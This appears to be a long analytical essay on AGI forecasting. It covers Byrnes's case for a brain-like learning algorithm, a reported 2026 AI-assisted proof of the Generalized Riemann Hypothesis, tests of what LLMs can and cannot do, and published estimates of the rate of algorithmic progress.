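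An estimate based on one lifetime of learning leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asks why the compute needed for training shouldn't be closer to evolution's total. Byrnes could answer that everything evolution learned had to fit in the genome, which holds very little information. But even a short program can take an enormous amount of compute to find. Researchers would need far more compute than a lifetime of learning if they had to search for the brain's design by trial and error, as evolution did, but not if they can work it out by thinking, running small experiments or studying brains.

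### Why the last stretch might be quick

Byrnes estimates that once the new method first does something impressive that LLMs cannot, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. These estimates exclude the work needed to get to that first result. He defines superintelligence as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. At the low end, a single training run might go from the first impressive result to superintelligence within a week.

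Byrnes bases this on the contrast between imitating people and working things out alone. Imitation makes LLMs useful early, but he thinks their abilities don't extend far beyond what people already know. A person who hears something she doesn't understand will usually say "huh?" and try to make sense of it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, whereas an LLM trained on text without grammar would never do that.

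AlphaZero, which Byrnes uses as his comparison, never imitated people, so the skill of human players set no limit on its own. Greenblatt, in his comment on the essay, gives figures for a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero. At hour 15 of a training run it was about as good as the thousandth-best human player, and by hour 40 it was somewhat better than the best. (He warns that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look faster than it was.)

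But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules are exact, practice games take very few resources, and every game has a clear winner. A system learning to run a company would get slow and ambiguous feedback, and its mistakes would cost money. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can pass the human level without its progress slowing much, but only where it can practise without limit.

Byrnes also argues that a slow transition would need some obstacle that takes years to remove and that blocks superintelligence without also blocking impressive work, and he cannot think of one. A brain-like system would need language and sound reasoning even to be useful, and once it had them, developers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster or make copies of it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look it up in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain.

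One commenter replies that researchers could still be missing many ideas. Evolution improves a brain through small changes, each of which has to be useful when it appears. The human brain might therefore combine, say, twenty innovations, and researchers who had found only a few of them would have a system comparable to an unskilled worker, or an AGI that was absurdly expensive to run. Another commenter points out that researchers need not find the parts in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes agrees that the brain has many essential parts, but he thinks a system that lacked any of them would not be impressive.

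His answer depends on when he starts counting. He counts from when a new method becomes impressive, which requires it to do something that LLMs cannot, so every improvement in LLMs moves that point closer to superintelligence. This makes his claim that the remaining time will be short easier to believe than it first sounds, but also less informative, because more of the research will happen before he starts counting.

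Greenblatt thinks developers would use human data to help the new method learn. Training it to imitate a huge amount of this data, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP's worth, could yield useful products early. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He imagines a module in someone's brain that made her automatically repeat whatever she heard others say, and expects it would interfere with her understanding. He accepts that learning to *predict* what other people will say is useful. Greenblatt replies that it doesn't matter whether the training is called imitation or prediction, as long as human data helps the system progress more smoothly through the range of human ability.

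Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about hardware. Greenblatt expects the first powerful version to run on a large cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes's figures partly support Greenblatt's view. His 2023 one-card estimate was for three years after people widely knew how to build such an AI, which left time to make it efficient. In 2025 he predicted that most of that work would happen before anyone takes notice, and he has since argued that the many efficiency gains in LLMs came from features a brain-like system would not share. That may be correct, but it is a prediction about an algorithm nobody has seen.

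### Would someone have found it already?

Companies would pay a fortune for a much better learning algorithm, so the fact that nobody has found one could be a sign that none exists. Byrnes, who associates this objection with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he lists some exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

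Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It was still unproved in June 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, but nobody concluded from this that no proof existed. Byrnes added that the proof might not even be complicated, since many proofs that took great effort to find look elegant afterwards. He answered "Maybe! But not necessarily" to the suggestion that companies would surely have solved it by now if they had spent billions on it.

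The problem was solved seventeen months later, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker, and the parts that the theorems depend on through a second, independently written checker, and finding no errors with either.

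Byrnes can no longer use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an open problem, but its history supports his main point. The proof existed all along, and 167 years of failed attempts were no useful guide to when someone would find it. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

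So far, the proof doesn't support the idea of hidden simplicity. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is 60,000 pages long, though Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions. Someone may find an elegant version, but the first solution to a very hard problem can evidently be enormous, and the same could be true of a learning algorithm.

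The analogy is also imperfect. In the case of the proof, mathematicians knew exactly what they were looking for, and a computer could confirm the answer within a day. Researchers have no such test for a new learning algorithm. By Byrnes's own account, the right one will look worse than an LLM for most of its development, so researchers could find it and then give up on it.

### Whether LLMs get there first

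Some critics of Byrnes expect LLMs to reach superintelligence before any other method gets going. He disagrees, and adds that the answer should be clear quite soon. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is roughly a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the main method behind it, at least until AI can do all AI research.

Others expect LLMs to discover the new method. Byrnes replied in 2025 that LLMs would help only as other research tools do, such as Google or PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The Riemann proof makes that comparison hard to defend. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, something no software library has contributed. Claude still had an expert to guide it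 and a checker to catch its mistakes, so the proof doesn't show that an LLM could find a new learning algorithm alone. But a researcher looking for one now has much better help than Byrnes assumed.

He also replied that it wouldn't matter much to him who made the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards, when he expects a system that needs so few chips to be very hard to regulate. It matters a great deal for a forecast, however, because if LLMs can speed up the search, improvements in LLMs could bring the new method sooner, even if LLMs never become AGI themselves.

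### When someone might find it

Byrnes forecasts superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025, or roughly 2030 to 2050, but he doesn't derive this range from the brain. He bases the lower end on his impression of current research, which makes him doubt that anyone will succeed within five years. For the upper end, he sees no way to rule out that a hard problem will stay unsolved until 2050, and he accepts that it could take longer.

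The human brain shows that better learning methods exist, but it hardly indicates when anyone will find them. Birds had always shown that a heavy object could fly, yet nobody in 1800 could have used them to work out that the first aeroplane would take off in 1903. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* takes the same facts as a reason to worry less. The commenter argues that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, so there is no compelling reason to expect a replacement for LLMs within five or ten years if they stall.

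The best reply to this in the discussion is that compute has become much cheaper. Another commenter puts one human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimated in 2025 that this much compute cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. For most of the history of neuroscience and AI, nobody could have trained a brain-sized system even with the right algorithm. Now a university group could afford several attempts. Past failures are therefore weaker evidence about the next decade than they seem, if lack of compute was part of what held researchers back. Carlsmith drew a more cautious conclusion from similar numbers. He thought existing computers might already be powerful enough, but stressed that the software could be very hard to create and that human-level AI need not come soon.

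The commenter who gave the prices puts the chance of AGI within ten years at around 20% if LLM progress fizzles out. Byrnes doesn't say what probability he means by "probably". If he means an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives within his range, spread evenly across it, with a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and 10% that it arrives later or never, his forecast implies about an 18% chance by mid-2032 and 30% by mid-2035.

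## What current systems can and cannot do, and what that says about the path

Byrnes assumes that LLMs will never become AGI. One way to check this is to look at what they can already do. An impressive result is evidence against the assumption only if it would be more likely if present methods lead to AGI than if they fall short.

Suppose a forecaster thinks those two cases equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. A laboratory then announces a result that was three times likelier if present methods suffice. She multiplies her odds by three:

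1/1 × 3/1 = 3/1

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 3/4, or 75%. If the result had been equally likely in both cases, she would have stayed at 50%, however surprising it was.

The forecaster in the earlier table also began with 50% on present methods. If she raises that to 75% and shrinks her other two weights in proportion, her chance of AGI by 2032 rises from 43% to 51%. A result that is three times more likely if present methods fall short would instead lower her chance from 43% to 34%. Fairly strong evidence about the method therefore has a fairly small effect on her forecast of the date, unless it also changes her view of how fast each path is.

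Two unrelated results of this strength would take her odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Two similar results would move her less, because once she has seen an LLM prove one hard theorem, a second is much less surprising on either view.

### The abilities critics find missing

Critics of LLMs keep returning to the same few abilities:

- continual learning: people learn throughout their lives, but an LLM's weights stop changing when its training ends;
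- data efficiency: a person can often learn from one or two examples, whereas AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games;
- hierarchical planning: moving house includes hiring a van, which includes finding a driving licence, and people can change one part of such a plan without discarding the rest;
- learning from video: a model can give every possible next token of a text a probability, but video has no such convenient units, because a single pixel means almost nothing;
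- reliability: a system that is right nine times in ten is of little use for a job that people do correctly 99.999% of the time;
- original concepts: people invent new ideas as well as combining old ones.

LeCun's 2022 plan for a different kind of AI is largely about planning, video and learning from less data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if LLMs disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be reliability. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, requires AGI to match people in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability and original ideas, and gives it less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years.

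### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on original ideas

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, is mainly about original concepts. They discussed a system stronger than AGI as defined here, one that could do almost anything better than people can. Demski initially put the chance of it arriving by about 2030 at 50 to 60%. Benson-Tilsen gave the laboratories' current work less than a 4% chance of producing it by then, and in the comments put his overall figure at 0.5 to 1%.

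Demski's argument is based on how training has changed. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best do what people write about in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. The reasoning models of 2024 also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, even if no person could have produced those answers. The laboratories had made two such changes in a few years, so Demski expected more of them.

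He compares AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water has been rising exponentially and is now several feet deep, so he worries that it will soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen replies that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, which is now fully open. He means that LLMs improved by absorbing what people had already written, which can only happen once. He also thinks that when LLMs learned to converse, observers concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but should also have concluded that conversation takes less intelligence than they had thought.

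Demski and Benson-Tilsen agree that they differ on whether the essential ingredients of intelligence are within reach of the models and training data that laboratories will have in the near future. Demski thinks they are, and Benson-Tilsen sees no reason to believe it. Benson-Tilsen points out that mathematicians publish finished proofs but hardly ever record the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them, so training on proofs gives a model very little information about how people make discoveries. Demski expects more of the same training to overcome this, because a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems will at some point have to invent new abstractions while it reasons, when memorised ones are no longer enough.

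Benson-Tilsen and Demski also disagree about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained transformers on about as much language as a person encounters and reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen concludes only that the models were much worse than current ones. Demski thinks the result was good for such small budgets, and that a large laboratory could go much further if it tried.

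By the end, Demski had come down to about 30%. He had worked out that his forecast would come true only if one or two more changes in training were enough, or if scaling alone succeeded before its funding ran out around 2028. Benson-Tilsen was still asking what justified even 30%.

Benson-Tilsen also made some predictions that others can check, though he distrusts such tests. He said that in the next few years LLMs probably would not:

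- produce, on their own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their human colleagues;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000).

### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. He thought the obstacles probably included long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, but said they might soon be overcome. In October, Bouchard wrote that LLMs had produced trillions of tokens without a single new scientific discovery. Early in 2026 Litt told Epoch AI that models had not really solved any problem that needed creativity.

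The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after Litt's first remark, and it was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. OpenAI alone published work on 372 problems on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 have full solutions. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

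Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. A program can disprove a claim about all numbers of some kind by searching through an enormous number of candidates for one that breaks it, whereas a proof has to cover every case, which usually takes an argument. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder puts the share of counterexamples at a fifth for AI, slightly below the quarter for people over the past decade.

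The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. One of OpenAI's papers shows that the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about cannot lie in the outer parts of the region where mathematicians had to look for them, a result that specialists had thought far out of reach. Yet Leech and colleagues tentatively rate its originality as low, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), calls two of the other solutions "deeply creative". Both apply a favourite trick of his, to problems that he says could hardly be further apart. He adds that human mathematicians also tend to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

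These judgements are more compatible than they seem. In *What Is Creativity?*, Aschieri distinguishes solving problems by analysing and modifying known concepts from creating new concepts that are valuable in themselves. LLMs now do the first extremely well, for example by using Sauer's trick in an unexpected place, but they show much less sign of doing the second. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August 2026 that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

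The view that LLMs mostly memorise made these results very unlikely, so it has lost most of its credibility. Benson-Tilsen's view has held up better, because he asked for new concepts rather than new theorems before the results came in. Demski warned that critics can always redefine creativity as whatever AI cannot yet do, but Benson-Tilsen has not had to do that here. Taking both kinds of critic into account, a forecaster should treat the year's mathematics as perhaps two or three times more likely if present methods suffice than if they do not, and a factor of ten would be hard to defend.

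### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

Progress has also sped up outside mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures: a general index of capabilities, an index of mathematics tests, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the following months.

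Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best, starting higher than the old line and rising two to three times as fast. This supports Demski's view that laboratories can find a new kind of training when the old one brings less improvement. The reasoning models were still LLMs, so the change stayed within present methods.

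WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories had not been training for. Its data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward the correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. A critic who expects LLMs to master checkable tasks and stall elsewhere would have predicted much the same pattern.

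### Easy questions, asked many times

Another way to look for a missing ability is to test strong models on things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of a panel of earlier models had failed each question, and at least three of four people had solved the original version in each group.

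The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, under which a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The real scores are higher because each model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same questions.

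But failing one variant of a question only weakly predicts failing the others, whereas a model that could not count would get all four counting variants wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the groups of variants, and would have passed 77.4% if its failures had been independent. The models seem to have the skills but apply them unevenly, which looks more like a shortage of training than a missing mechanism.

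People are not perfectly reliable either. Individuals answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the ones people found hard. The best models scored higher, although nobody tested whether people repeat their mistakes. Critics often demand that AI be "as reliable as a human", but that comparison requires a human score on the same task, which they seldom give.

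About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score under the strict standard from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. This is roughly what LeCun's view would predict, because a system that learned mainly from text can misread a picture and then reason at great length from that mistake.

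But newer versions of the same models did much better. On vision, under the strict standard, scores rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. All four models came out within about four months. The companies have not explained how they made these gains, but gains that fast suggest that present methods can close much of the gap.

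Other tests of vision are less clear. Of 518 questions in *HumanVQA* (2026) that nearly everyone gets right, only two were missed by nine or more of eleven strong models, so there seems to be no large class of easy pictures that LLMs as a group cannot handle. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of the questions were missed by all eight models in the original comparison. And when five or more models fail a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), typically 80% of them fail for the same reason. Shared mistakes could come from a weakness in the models' common design, but they could equally come from similar training data, which would be easier to fix.

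### Baumann's test

In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), Tobias Baumann argued that if AGI were close, there would be "ground-breaking progress all the time". He had seen nothing comparable to AlphaGo's March 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol in the two and a half years since. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 or 2%.

By Baumann's own standard, the evidence now supports short timelines, though it used to count against them. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, from August 2026, notes that leading models struggled with arithmetic three years earlier and were about as good as the best school pupils a year earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked several famous lists of open problems in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found that AI had helped to solve three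 of the problems in 2026 by mid-August, before the largest results of the year.

Recent breakthroughs in mathematics are weaker evidence that AGI is near than the word "ground-breaking" suggests. Baumann wanted milestones on the way to *general* intelligence, such as a system that trains on one game and can then play many others well. LLMs do transfer skills between subjects, but most of the recent milestones are in mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check. Frequent breakthroughs there are likely if AGI is near, but they are also fairly likely if LLMs will excel at mathematics and stop short of AGI.

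In 2018, the test also missed the transformer, which had appeared in the middle of the period that Baumann considered empty. His test can show that an established method is advancing quickly, but it cannot distinguish an unproven method from a lack of progress.

Baumann considered whether progress might speed up later, but doubted it. He thought AI would have to be highly intelligent before it could help much with research, and that more money could not quickly produce more talented researchers. Yet three of Epoch AI's four measures did speed up, apparently because of a better training method. His ten-year forecast runs until late 2028, so it could still prove correct, but he would need better reasons for it now.

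### More training or a new method

Planning has improved a great deal, at least in programming. A commenter on the 2025 dialogue considered poor planning the real weakness of LLMs, since Claude had just run a small vending-machine business worse than a teenager would. The commenter promised to reconsider if AI could complete realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours. AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which seems to meet that condition. But running a company gives slower feedback than writing software, and developers can train models on long business tasks only if they can find some way to score them.

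Continual learning is a different sort of problem because the limitation comes from how LLMs are designed. An LLM with fixed weights cannot learn permanently from its work, however much training it had beforehand. With present methods, developers can give it a longer memory for the current task, let it keep notes, or retrain it every few weeks on records of what it did. These methods might be enough for jobs where good notes would bring a newcomer up to date, but probably not for jobs where an experienced worker knows things that nobody could write down. Those jobs may need a system that keeps adjusting its weights as it works.

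The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about data efficiency, because the models that produced them had enormous amounts of training data. They therefore don't count against Benson-Tilsen's prediction that LLMs will go on needing far more data than people. This inefficiency might not matter much for AGI. Where a computer can check the answers, a model can make up for it with millions of practice problems. It would matter in work with few examples and no way to practise, such as negotiating a peace treaty or managing a rare kind of accident.

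Original concepts are the hardest case to settle because nobody has a good automatic test for them. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that an idea is worth having, so current training has little to reward. A developer might try rewarding new definitions that make many other proofs shorter. If mathematicians then adopted those definitions in their own work, Benson-Tilsen's clearest prediction would be wrong, and more training would have been enough. If LLMs kept proving famous theorems for years without producing a concept that anyone wanted to use, the case for a new method would be much stronger than it is today.

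## Estimates of algorithmic progress from the record of released models

A forecast of when current methods might lead to AGI also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress. Several groups have estimated this speed from released models, and their central estimates range from about 3× to about 60× a year. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls to a third in twelve months.

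### Following the least compute

The simplest method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the surge of interest in deep learning. They retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over those seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7× gain in efficiency per year. This was already faster than Bio Anchors assumed.

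Retraining every LLM would cost far too much. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, relied instead on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30.
2. Find the first model in the data that reached it.
3. Keep each later model that reached the score with less compute than any model before it.
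4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models, and fit a straight line.

For a score of 30, this leaves five models, released between December 2024 and September 2025. The line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 17 each year. Scher repeated the calculation for twelve scores. The median rate was 16× a year, while an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57×.

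As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and was more capable, though it used roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

### Fitting a formula to many models

Tracking the least compute needed to reach a given capability leaves out most of the models in the record. The alternative is to assume a formula that relates capability to compute and date, and fit it to all the models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did this for image classification and attributed about 45% of the improvement to more compute, about 45% to better algorithms, and the other 10% to larger datasets.

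Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship:

*L* = *p*/*N*ᵅ + *q*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is a model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. The other letters are constants. Ho and his co-authors assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors every year, and searched for the factors that best reproduced the errors of real models. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7× reduction each year, which people usually round to 3×.

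Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a single capability score calculated from 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their formula is simpler:

score = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* measures how strongly compute affects the score, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of the same generation share their algorithms and data, so compute should explain the differences in score. The average *k* was 0.168. They then calculated *b* for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get one year's improvement from compute alone, ln(*F*) would have to rise by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying *F* by e^1.77, or about 6.

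In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that AI completes in 50% of attempts. Their formula gives about 3.5× a year.

| Source | Models | Fall in compute needed, per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
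| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Recent LLMs | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across Llama generations) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | LLMs with a METR time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Scher, median | LLMs, 2023–2025 | 16× | none given |
| Scher, overall view | The same, plus earlier studies | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
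| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | All training, including later stages | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The 2024 paper's narrow interval is misleading, because a later calculation with updated data widened it to between 1.5× and 64×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of roughly 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also pooled the 2024 paper's estimate with three others.

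The agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. The three from 2025 all use Epoch AI's compute figures, so an error in those figures could affect all three. Epoch AI's best guess also comes from someone who worked on the 2024 paper.

### The frontier and catching up

Scher estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models for a given amount of compute. The first AGI will by definition do things that no earlier system could, so its arrival date depends on frontier progress. Catch-up progress affects how soon other developers could follow. At 16× a year, they could train an equivalent system two years later with 1/256 of the compute.

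Catching up is probably easier. A small model can learn from the output of a larger one that already has the ability, and developers know that what they are attempting is possible. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 LLMs and found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. But they attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

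They probably overstate how much compute contributed. Their frontier starts with Llama 2 and ends with GPT-4.5, which used almost 5,000 times as much compute. But GPT-4 came out before Llama 2 and used far more compute than it did. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5× a year, which would be less than a hundredfold over the same period. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues suggests a more even split. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and better algorithms and data would have raised them by about 0.3 with no extra compute.

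How much the rate of algorithmic progress affects the date of AGI depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI from present methods needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. The wait would be as follows.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait if training compute grows 5× a year | Wait if training compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.0 years | 13.3 years |
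| 3× | 3.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 10× | 2.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 50× | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

The choice between 3× and 10× moves the date by only a year if compute keeps growing quickly, but by more than four years if compute stops growing. The true waits in the last column would probably be longer, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments, so in their model it slows in proportion when compute growth slows.

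Algorithmic progress of 3× to 10× a year seems reasonable for the frontier, though the true rate could be lower or higher. The estimates above 10× come mostly from studies of catching up to the frontier.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Few models can be used for these estimates because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. For a score of 45, Scher's method gives a rate of 30,000× a year. The first model in the data to reach that score was Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, although no one had invented a vastly better algorithm in that week. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

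A commenter on Scher's post suspected that wasteful models like Grok 3 were producing the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

Estimates made by fitting a formula also rest on little data. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates *k* from only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give a *k* of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. A lower *k* suggests that extra compute helps less, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and data.

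The 2024 paper also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the most skilled laboratories also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the gains from skill to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data, the estimate is too high. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or as 93%.

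Whitfill also compared the 2024 paper with experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the algorithm the same. The experiments found a much stronger effect of data, with an exponent β of 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 paper. Taken at face value, this means the paper's growth rate is about nine times too high. Since growth compounds, correcting it would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways, including model size.

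Such a drastic correction seems unlikely. Mertens and colleagues allowed efficiency to differ between major developers and found gaps of up to 61-fold. They still found that progress shared by the whole field had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year.

Training aimed at particular benchmarks raises the estimates. When a developer trains a model on the kinds of questions in an index, the model's score rises more than its general ability, and newer models have had more of this training. Epoch AI thinks the effect is real but fairly small, since models also improve on tasks that nobody specifically trained them on.

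Poor coverage of later training stages can make the estimates too low or too high. The 2024 paper covers only the text-prediction stage, so it leaves out reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning training was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The other studies include some of these gains but usually omit the compute used in the later stages, which makes new models appear to have needed less training compute than they did. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which none of these estimates of training efficiency counts.

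Neither method allows for scale-dependent improvements, which had large effects in the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

A direct comparison of two models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and the scores of other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

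### Better data or better algorithms

The neuroscientist Beren Millidge argues that most of this "algorithmic" progress comes from better data. Early LLMs learned from lightly filtered web pages. Newer ones learn from carefully selected text, synthetic data (examples that other AI models have generated) and problems that experts have written and solved for them. Much of this material targets the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge points out that Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better.

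AI companies' spending on training data supports his view. Surge AI, which supplies them with this data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. The Phi models also support his view. These small LLMs learned largely from synthetic data and are unusually capable for their size.

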